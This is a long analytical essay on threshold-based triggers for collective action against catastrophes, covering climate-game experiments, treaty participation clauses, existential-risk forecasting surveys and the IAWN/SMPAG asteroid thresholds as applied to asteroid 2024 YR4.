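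Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived the most uncertainty at which players in the same game can sustain the safe outcome. The range of possible thresholds must be no wider than the loss from disaster divided by the net cost of a chip, here €15 / €0.95, or 15.8 chips. With a range of 10 chips, withholding one raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points and costs the player €1.50 on average, more than the €0.95 saved. With a range of 20, withholding one costs only €0.75 on average, less than the amount saved.

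The results, from 500 students, changed close to where the formula said they should. When the line lay between 145 and 155 chips, four groups of ten bought enough to be safe for certain, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group failed. (The results for the known line and for the widest range match those of 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and don't count as a replication.)

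The formula is also somewhat encouraging for global catastrophes, because the tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss. If failure had cost each player €150, the players could have tolerated a range of 158 chips. The experiment by Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson is consistent with this. They recruited 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines and had them play 20 rounds in groups of four. In one version, each round carried a 40 per cent chance of a check, and a group that had paid in too little lost everything it had accumulated. When the required amount varied between 50 and 70 units instead of staying at 60, players paid more, and contributions moved towards 70.

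The stakes were much higher relative to the cost of paying than in Barrett and Dannenberg, which could explain the apparent contradiction between the results. Withholding one unit saved a player 0.6 of a unit but raised the chance of losing everything by about 2 percentage points. Paying was worthwhile once a player had more than about 32 units, which took only a round or two.

### Warnings that arrive late

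Scientists may learn more about a tipping point as it comes closer. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) added this kind of learning to Milinski's game, which they ran with 240 people in Western Australia. Players made proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6, and groups that fell short of the threshold faced a 90 per cent loss. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of them received an unexpected warning in round 6 that narrowed the range.

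| What the groups knew | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 in round 6 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 in round 6 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement from 42 to 61 per cent could be chance. The groups that received the warning aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Another $2 from each player would have removed the danger, but only two of the ten groups paid that much.

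Unequal wealth also makes coordination harder. In a 2011 experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, software set the payments for the first three rounds so that three players paid the maximum and three paid nothing. The players who had kept their money mostly went on paying less, and only two groups in ten reached the target. When players could announce pledges, six groups in ten reached it, because the rich could promise to make up the difference and the poor believed them. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* both report that the poor often still carry more than their share.

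When Milinski and colleagues added an intermediate target at the halfway point, slightly more groups reached the final target. Payments rose before the intermediate target, dropped sharply after it and then rose again. Negotiators who design a tiered threshold might expect the same temporary drop after each tier.

### What students can show about states

Success rates with a known threshold vary widely between experiments. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), every group with a known threshold reached it, compared with half of Milinski's groups at 90 per cent risk. Barrett thought the failures in Milinski's experiment were "almost surely" due to players being unable to communicate. But *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (Luo, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) also banned communication, and 88 per cent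 of its groups succeeded. Success rates were 88 or 94 per cent even when players faced a separate 20 per cent risk of losing their money whatever the group did. Luo and colleagues had replaced the 90 per cent chance of losing everything with a certain loss of 90 per cent, and they spent the contributions on real carbon permits. Either change might explain why more of their groups succeeded than Milinski's.

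The contrast is larger at 50 per cent risk. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports an online version with groups of four, in which 91 per cent of groups succeeded in one treatment, compared with only one in ten in the 2008 experiment. Success rates from these games should not be treated as forecasts for governments. It is better established that wide uncertainty about the threshold harms cooperation, because the effect appears in separate experiments in Germany and Australia, in both single-round and repeated games.

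A group that reaches the target isn't necessarily responding to the danger. Huynh and colleagues had five commercial AI models play Milinski's game, and four of them paid roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. People may also share equally out of habit, so only experiments that vary the risk or the uncertainty can show whether either matters.

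Such experiments can isolate a cause in a way no study of treaties can, and they show whether ordinary people respond to incentives roughly as the theory predicts. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be among governments. Luo's participants earned an average of €4.33 from the game, and none risked losing a job or an election by choosing wrongly. The experimenters told players the probabilities, which governments seldom know, and most groups were made up of equals.

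Some of these differences should make cooperation easier for states, since diplomats can talk for years and a government can punish a free rider through trade or aid. Others make it harder, since the players learned the result within the hour, whereas the benefits of preventing a catastrophe may go to people not yet born. According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, Milinski and colleagues found that cooperation fell when the reward came weeks later, and fell further when it went to future generations.

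### An agreed line where nature supplies none

Barrett's result seems discouraging for trigger thresholds, because nobody knows the exact tipping point for most dangers. One reply is that a politically agreed line could help governments cooperate as a known tipping point would. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had arranged nothing beforehand, and many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called this a focal point, an answer people choose because it stands out and each expects the others to see it too. A round number in a treaty might also be a focal point, and governments would know it exactly because they had chosen it.

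Focal points clearly matter in the experiments. With a known line and a known loss, 83 per cent of Barrett and Dannenberg's players proposed 150 chips, and the most common purchase was 15, an equal share. But a focal point helps people choose between outcomes that each of them would be willing to stick to, and when the line is too uncertain, the only such outcome is the bad one. In Hurlstone's game, the average proposal became the group's official target, but agreeing on it did not change what a player gained by holding money back. Groups facing wide uncertainty pledged less than the target and paid less than they had pledged.

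A penalty for crossing the agreed threshold would change countries' incentives. Barrett suggests, as a joke, programming a Doomsday Machine to cause a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reach a set level. Trade restrictions are a milder penalty. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. A country that stayed out therefore stood to lose more than it saved, if enough others joined.

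A trigger threshold also sets only when governments start acting, whereas players in these games know how much effort is enough. Engineers can estimate how hard a spacecraft must push an asteroid to deflect it. But governments facing a new virus might agree on when to begin and still not know how much testing or vaccine would stop it, so each could hope that the others' efforts would be enough. A treaty can reduce this problem by fixing each country's contribution in advance, along with the trigger.

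The 1.5 and 2 °C limits on global warming are the best-known test of an agreed threshold. The 1992 climate convention committed states to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the danger numerically. Historians usually trace the 2 °C figure to Nordhaus, who observed in the 1970s that warming of 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside its range of the past several hundred thousand years. European ministers adopted the figure in 1996, and the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 presented it as "the scientific view". Hurlstone and colleagues point out that scientists did not agree on where the danger began. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted the number to come from science because one chosen politically would not be credible. In Cancun in 2010, governments were already discussing 1.5 °C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 contains both figures.

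Governments then behaved much like the players who faced an uncertain threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg judged that the pledges made under the Copenhagen Accord virtually guaranteed missing the 2 °C target, and the first pledges under the Paris Agreement were also too small for its goals. Warming reached 1.45 °C in 2023, and in 2024 the yearly average passed 1.5 °C for the first time. No joint emergency measure followed, because the agreement names two levels of warming but doesn't specify who decides whether they have been crossed or what happens if they are. It also doesn't specify over how many years to average the temperature. In January 2025 the United States gave notice that it would leave the agreement.

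The temperature goals may still have done some good. Forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen since 2015, though partly because solar and wind power became cheaper. In another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, which Hurlstone and colleagues cite, groups facing an uncertain threshold contributed more than groups with no threshold. The temperature goals suggest that a prominent number is not enough by itself to make countries cooperate, but they are poor evidence against triggers that have consequences.

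### Treaties that bind only when enough states join

Negotiators can also include a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty binds nobody until a stated number of countries have joined, to reassure each state that it will not be bound alone. Such a clause is a formula trigger in which the quantity is the number of ratifications and the consequence is the treaty's entry into force.

If the six players in Milinski's game could sign a contract under which each pays €20 only if all six sign, signing would be safe, because a signer would pay nothing if anyone else refused. Once the other five had signed, the last player could sign and keep €20, or refuse and keep €4 on average.

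This arrangement is weak because the other five may not carry out their threat to do nothing. If the sixth player refuses, they could still reach the target by paying €24 each. They would keep €16 each, which is better than the €4 they could expect from doing nothing. A player who foresees this will refuse to pay and keep the full €40. If the minimum were lowered to five, the contract itself would allow one player to free-ride in the same way.

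Barrett argues that a treaty can close this gap when the threshold is known and the danger is severe. If one player withdraws, the other five should pay only €84 in total. The outsider can then do no better than pay the missing €36, which leaves it with €4 instead of the €20 that a member would keep. But this works only if the five can commit to stopping at €84 and everyone knows that the target is exactly €120. In Barrett's model without a catastrophic threshold, at most three countries stay in a treaty, however many negotiate it.

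A high minimum also gives power to the last states needed to reach it. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, required ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries that produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States declined to join, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, and it came into force only in 2005. The Paris Agreement needed 55 states with 55 per cent of world emissions and reached that mark in less than a year. Joining was easier because each government set its own target and faced no penalty for missing it.

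## Surveys and forecasts: can the probabilities be known?

If a trigger is set at a probability, someone has to estimate that probability. For most global catastrophes, estimates differ so much that the choice of estimator can decide whether the trigger fires. A treaty that takes effect after 55 ratifications avoids this problem because ratifications can be counted.

The most reliable method is physical calculation, which astronomers used to get their figure for 2024 YR4. The next best is to count past events. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, puts the chance of a volcanic supereruption at about 1 in 15,000 a year. That figure is based on a geological record that is incomplete but includes past supereruptions.

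For nuclear war, people disagree even about what to count. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asked forecasters about nuclear war in 2022, some counted no nuclear catastrophes in 77 years, because the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one event or two. One event in 77 years is a rate of 1.3 per cent a year. If the count is zero, statisticians often use the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 3/77, or about 4 per cent a year, and any lower rate also fits the record.

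A third method breaks the path to disaster into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose the world has had ten serious nuclear near misses in 80 years. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, the yearly probability of war would be 0.125 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance each, it would be 1.25 per cent. Forecasters who used this method in 2022 noted that governments may be keeping some near misses secret, and that judging how close each one came is very subjective.

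The weakest method is to ask people what they think. For AI and engineered diseases there is often little else.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had predicted political and economic events unusually well in earlier contests. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote up their arguments and had the chance to revise their numbers.

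Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward forecasters for accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will predict. FRI explained in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that bonuses went to people who did this well and also wrote persuasive arguments. The method discourages careless answers, but it can't correct an error that the whole group shares.

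A catastrophe, in the tournament, meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

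Forecasters also disagree about pandemics. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at about 0.01 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier put the risk from engineered pandemics over a similar period at about 3 per cent, though his figure also covers permanent collapse.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of debate, despite the incentives to share good arguments. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they faced no risk of being embarrassed by the results for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

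In the discussion below FRI's announcement, some participants blamed the format, complaining of slow comment threads, hasty notes and too much work. Others pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously. The experts who stayed may therefore have been more worried than their colleagues.

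FRI later scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then, and published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Both groups also overestimated green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

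Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that always predicted no change, but the median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate. The most important result for a trigger is that people's accuracy on these questions was unrelated to their views of the long-term risks. The experts' better record on AI progress is some evidence that they understood its speed, but little evidence about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

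### The yearly risk of nuclear war

In 2024, FRI and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Participants received $525 on average and could later win prizes for good arguments and accuracy. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys.

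*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a median forecast of 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. A separate sample of the public gave 10 per cent. The experts disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ran from 1 to 18.5 per cent, compared with 0.15 to 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters.

Forecasts over different periods are easier to compare as yearly rates. If the probability over n years is p, the constant yearly probability that would produce it is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>1/n</sup>. The table applies this formula to several surveys that Williams and colleagues list, and to their own.

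| Who answered | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Death of 10% of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Death of 10% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
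| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

Some of the spread is justified, because a single nuclear attack is more likely than a war that kills millions. But the superforecasters surveyed in 2024 gave about the same yearly rate for 10 million deaths as those surveyed in 2022 gave for some 800 million. The smaller disaster must be at least as likely as the larger one, and is probably much more likely. The two groups answered two years apart and may have had few members in common, so this doesn't show that any forecaster was inconsistent, but it suggests that numbers this small are only rough.

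### Surveys about AI

The gap is even wider for AI. In a follow-up to the tournament, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12 per cent.

FRI now also runs a regular survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and the public, which it described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 it asked them about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. The experts' medians appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

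| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The comparison helps explain where experts think the danger comes from, but it also means that a single figure for "the risk from AI" depends on an unstated assumption about how fast AI improves. Opinions about the pace of AI shift over time. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A trigger tied to such a panel could fire because its members had changed their minds, even without an identifiable event.

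### One threshold, two answers

The nuclear survey shows that whether a risk crosses the threshold for action can depend on whom governments ask. Suppose the nuclear-armed states are considering measures that would halve the risk and cost $500 billion, an invented figure, up to 2045. The median expert thought that six policies in the survey, including a secure crisis communications network for leaders, would together halve it. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people and each death counts as a loss of $5 million, the total loss is $50 trillion. The cost-loss rule then gives a threshold of 2 per cent.

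The measures would cost $500 billion. On average, they would avoid $1.25 trillion of losses if the probability is 5 per cent, as the experts estimate, but only $250 billion if it is 1 per cent, as the superforecasters estimate. Whether the states should pay for them therefore depends on which estimate is closer to the truth. Both deserve to be taken seriously, because the experts know more about nuclear weapons and the superforecasters have better records of prediction.

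A treaty would have to specify more than which group's forecasts to use, because answers varied widely within each group. At least a quarter of the superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent or more, which is above the threshold, and at least a quarter of the experts gave 1 per cent or less. A few very high answers can also pull a group's mean, which an expected-value calculation needs, far above its median. The superforecasters' mean may well have been above 2 per cent, in which case their median and mean would support opposite decisions.

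### Calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. Anyone can check this for rain within a few months, but a forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 will have only one result, which can't show whether a 10 per cent estimate was right.

Suppose an official thinks in 2024 that the experts' 5 per cent and the superforecasters' 1 per cent are equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe happens by 2045, an official who updates by Bayes' rule will be only 51 per cent confident in the superforecasters, up from 50. The experts' estimate implies a risk of 0.25 per cent a year, and rejecting it by the usual statistical standard would take about 1,200 years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late to help officials prevent it.

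Financial rewards can't do much to improve such forecasts either, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out. Under a common scoring rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result. If AI doesn't cause extinction, a forecast of 3 per cent gets a penalty of 0.0009, and a forecast of 0.4 per cent gets 0.000016. The first forecast is more than seven times the second, but the difference in score is so small that hardly anyone would work harder for it.

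The usual substitute is to check the same people on easier questions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for skilled forecasting concerns events one to six months away. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. When FRI asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, and gave different examples, the median estimate fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody tested them in the same way.

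AI forecasters don't remove the difficulty, because testing them requires questions that will be answered soon. In July 2026, FRI reported that AI models had matched superforecasters in a forecasting test. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes how much the test's scores on market questions show, since none of the 527 forecasters tested clearly beat the market price it was given.

### Should such numbers trigger policy?

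The US government faced this problem after Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. They commissioned RAND, which gave numerical estimates for some risks but declined to give them for others.

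| Danger | What Willis and colleagues gave |
|---|---|
| Asteroids | An impact by an object about 300 metres wide every 100,000 years or so, and by one about 3 kilometres wide every 10 million |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years |
| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4 °C |
| Nuclear war | Other people's estimates for this century, from negligible to more than 80% |
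| Severe pandemics | No number |
| AI | No number; "deeply uncertain" |

Willis and colleagues focused on how each disaster could unfold, how good the evidence was and where people could intervene, rather than on probabilities. The evidence for probabilities is thin, and they doubted that even careful surveys of experts could make up for this when a danger is very new or poorly understood. They expected to have low confidence in any such estimate for the foreseeable future. They also thought that ranking asteroids and AI on one scale would hide more than it revealed, because the processes behind them are so different.

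This is a good argument against letting a survey median trigger an expensive response by itself, but governments still need a probability. A government that refuses the $500 billion nuclear measures because the odds are unknown is acting as if the risk were below 2 per cent, and one that adopts them is acting as if it were higher. Because neither states the number it relies on, nobody can challenge it. The choice therefore implies a judgement about the odds, though this doesn't show that a panel's judgement is better than a minister's.

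Williams and colleagues add that stating a probability in words is no safer than giving a number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military chiefs put the chance of success at 30 per cent but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as favourable. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent. Williams and colleagues also concede that a number can suggest more certainty than the forecaster has, and advise forecasters to state how confident they are.

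### Making the estimates safer to use

Publishing a range shows which decisions depend on the disagreement. Suppose the crisis communications network cost $10 billion, another invented figure. The median superforecaster thought it would cut the risk by 15 per cent. With the same $50 trillion loss, the threshold is about 0.13 per cent, far below both groups' medians, so governments could build the network without deciding which group is right. They need to decide that only when a measure's threshold falls inside the range.

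Governments that tie action to a panel's forecast could choose the panel before a crisis, along with the question, the period and whether the median or the mean counts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, did something similar on a small scale after Russia invaded Ukraine. For *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, it recruited 13 people to forecast the nuclear risk in 2022, using criteria such as a score in the top 2 per cent and at least 75 forecasts on questions with known answers. Rules like these make it harder to pick a convenient panel after the danger appears, but panel members who know the trigger level could still shade their answers to get the decision they want.

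Another remedy is to base the trigger on a nearer event that everyone can observe and forecasters can be scored on. In the nuclear survey, participants estimated how their forecasts would change if certain events happened by 2030. Fighting between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year would roughly triple the median forecast in both groups. That would raise the median to about 15 per cent for experts and 3 per cent for superforecasters, both above the 2 per cent threshold. A trigger based on such fighting would avoid the dispute over which group to believe, but it would fire very late.

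These conditional forecasts can also rule out a poor indicator, even one that seems like an obvious alarm. An accidental nuclear explosion would not change the median forecast in either group. About 15 per cent of participants would lower their forecasts, because they thought such a shock might push governments to reduce the danger.

For AI, METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot of the same approach, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of several hypothetical developments in AI's ability to do AI research. FRI's 2026 panel also forecast smaller harms, with the median expert giving a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster giving 70 per cent. Scoring such forecasts can show who predicts the indicator well, but how closely the indicator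 is related to the risk of a catastrophe remains a matter of judgement.

The wording of a question also determines which events count. The same panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

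## Asteroids: a trigger set by calculated probability

Gravity almost entirely determines an asteroid's path, so astronomers seldom disagree about the odds of an impact the way forecasters disagree about nuclear war or AI. Asteroids are therefore the clearest working example of a trigger defined directly by a probability.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) run the international response to asteroids. Both began work in 2014, after the UN General Assembly welcomed an expert team's recommendations for such a response. IAWN finds and tracks asteroids and warns of possible impacts. SMPAG brings together space agencies to work out how a spacecraft could deflect one, but neither body can order a launch. NASA coordinates IAWN, which grew from eight signatories in early 2017 to 61, from 28 countries, by February 2025. The European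 Space Agency (ESA) chairs SMPAG, which has 20 member agencies.

### The three thresholds

The two bodies set out their thresholds in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017):

| Response | Probability of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | No limit stated |
| Planning on the ground begins | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
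| SMPAG starts planning options for space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

Judgement and convenience determined most of these numbers. The report calls 1 per cent "a compromise between not being overly alarmist and not warning too late", and adds that governments and the public can understand the figure. Another reason it gives is that an alert shows that IAWN is functioning. The 20-metre limit responds to the asteroid about 18 metres wide that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people. The 50-year limit leaves time to send a scouting mission first. IAWN's 2016 draft, *SMPAG Task 5.1 Criteria and Thresholds*, already had the two planning thresholds, but would have had IAWN warn of any possible impact, however unlikely, by an object over 10 metres.

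Nobody appears to have derived the levels from the costs of the responses, as the cost-loss rule would require. Under that rule, it is odd to require ten times the probability for planning an evacuation as for planning a space mission, since both start as cheap desk work. SMPAG explains that planners on the ground need to know the "risk corridor", the strip of Earth where the asteroid could land, and that a 10 per cent probability makes it possible to know this. But IAWN published a corridor for 2024 YR4 when the probability was 1.3 per cent. It ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, and it would have been about as long at 10 per cent, because a corridor shortens only once the uncertainty is smaller than Earth.

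Sources also differ on the warning threshold's time limit. The 2017 text has none, *About the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (Koschny, Fast and Kofler, 2024) gives 20 years, and *The Impact Hazard Assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia and colleagues, 2026) gives 50. The difference didn't matter for 2024 YR4, whose possible impact was less than eight years away, but it would for a possible impact in 2060.

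### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers use the Torino scale to communicate asteroid risk to the public. The scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of impact with the asteroid's estimated size. A rating of 10 means a certain impact likely to devastate the planet. A rating of 3 means at least a 1 per cent chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. The asteroid Apophis, about 335 metres wide, reached 4 in December 2004, when its probability of impact peaked at 2.7 per cent. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached a higher probability but was rated only 3 because it is smaller, about 60 metres wide.

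Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which compares the threat from one asteroid with the background risk, the chance that any object of the same size or larger will hit Earth by the same date:

Palermo value = log<sub>10</sub>[P / (f × T)], where f = 0.03 × E<sup>−0.8</sup>

P is the probability of impact, T is the number of years until it could happen, and f is the yearly frequency of impacts with an energy of at least E megatons of TNT. A value of 0 means the threat equals the background risk, and −2 means it is a hundredth as large.

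For 2024 YR4, an energy of 10 megatons gives an f of about 0.0048, or one impact every 210 years. With 7.8 years to go, the background risk was 3.7 per cent. At the peak probability of 3.1 per cent, the Palermo value was about −0.1, meaning the asteroid was almost as likely to hit Earth by 2032 as all other objects of its size or larger combined. However, its size was uncertain. Kofler gives a range of 2 to 30 megatons in *Protecting Earth from the asteroid impact hazard*, which would put the value anywhere from −0.6 to 0.3.

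The warning threshold depends far less on size. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide with a 0.9 per cent chance of hitting Earth in eight years would have a Palermo value above 4. If the impact killed everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 72 million. Yet this asteroid would not meet the formal threshold for a warning, while a 12-metre asteroid with a 1.1 per cent chance would. Astronomers publish impact probabilities anyway, so the larger asteroid would not go unreported, but a threshold for global catastrophes should be lower for larger objects.

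### 2024 YR4, step by step

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | A telescope in Chile discovers the asteroid two days after its closest approach. The first estimates give about a 0.05% chance of impact in 2032. |
| 27 January 2025 | The estimates of all three computing centres exceed 1% for the first time: 1.2% at NASA, 1.1% at ESA and 1.4% at NEODyS in Italy. |
| 29 January | IAWN sends its first notification, at 1.3%. |
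| 4 February | IAWN's steering committee sets rules for further notices. |
| 5 February | SMPAG concludes that it is too early to recommend space missions. |
| 18 February | The probability peaks at 3.1% at NASA, 2.8% at ESA and 2.3% at NEODyS. |
| 24 February | IAWN gives the all-clear at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000. |
| 5 March 2026 | NASA and ESA rule out an impact on the Moon as well. |

The 2017 thresholds had no rule for ending an alert, so the steering committee wrote one six days after the trigger was met. According to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), there would be another notice if the probability rose above 10 per cent, if it fell below 1 per cent, or if it was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view around April. In the last case, governments would have had to wait until 2028 for more observations from the ground.

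The trigger did not cover impacts on the Moon. By June 2025 the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon had reached 4.3 per cent, higher than its chance of hitting Earth had ever been. Debris from a lunar impact could have damaged satellites, but IAWN had no instructions to monitor such impacts. In February 2026 astronomers found the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope, two years before any ground-based telescope could have. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculate that it will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800.

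### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Astronomers never know an asteroid's orbit exactly. The positions the asteroid might occupy on the day of closest approach form a long, thin region, and the probability of impact is the share of that region that Earth covers, weighted by likelihood. New measurements shrink the region, so as long as Earth is still inside, it covers a larger share and the probability rises. Once the region no longer includes Earth, the probability drops to almost nothing.

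The final orbit of 2024 YR4 gives enough figures for a rough model. The asteroid is now on course to miss Earth by about 280,000 kilometres. Earth's gravity pulls passing objects in, so the target is about 16,700 kilometres wide, compared with 12,756 for the planet itself. Suppose that the best estimate of the miss distance had been 280,000 kilometres from the start, with a bell curve of possible errors around it. If w is the width of the target, d the estimated miss distance and σ the standard deviation of the errors, the probability of impact is about

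w / (σ√(2π)) × e<sup>−d²/(2σ²)</sup>

| Standard deviation, σ | Probability of impact |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.64% |
| 500,000 km | 1.1% |
| 280,000 km | 1.4% |
| 140,000 km | 0.64% |
| 70,000 km | 0.003% |

In this model, the probability peaks when the standard deviation equals the miss distance. The actual peak was higher because new measurements also moved the best estimate. A peak of 3.1 per cent is possible in the model only if the best estimate was then within about 130,000 kilometres of Earth. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that a bright Moon stopped observations for about a week in February, and that when observations resumed, data from one of the largest telescopes halved the probability in a day.

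*How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) had described this rise and fall as typical fifteen years earlier. The pattern doesn't mean that the early figures were too low. Of 1,000 asteroids that each have a 1.3 per cent chance of impact, 13 should hit. The probability for the other 987 should drop to zero, in many cases after rising first. No more than about 130 of the 1,000 should ever reach 10 per cent, because a tenth of those that do should hit and only 13 hits are expected. So at most about one in eight warnings issued at 1.3 per cent should lead to planning on the ground.

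### What the reviews found

Borzych (2025) interviewed 36 specialists for a NASA review of the episode, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, and concluded that everyone had sent the required notices. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, count 504 observations from 63 stations in less than six months. IAWN helped observatories share their schedules to avoid duplicating work on scarce large telescopes while still having more than one check the asteroid's position.

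Having three computing centres provided backup as well as a way to check results. On 8 January wildfires in California forced NASA's centre to evacuate and shut down its servers. One analyst, Davide Farnocchia, kept working from Idaho, and the two European centres carried on. Borzych counts this as a success but notes that few people can do such calculations.

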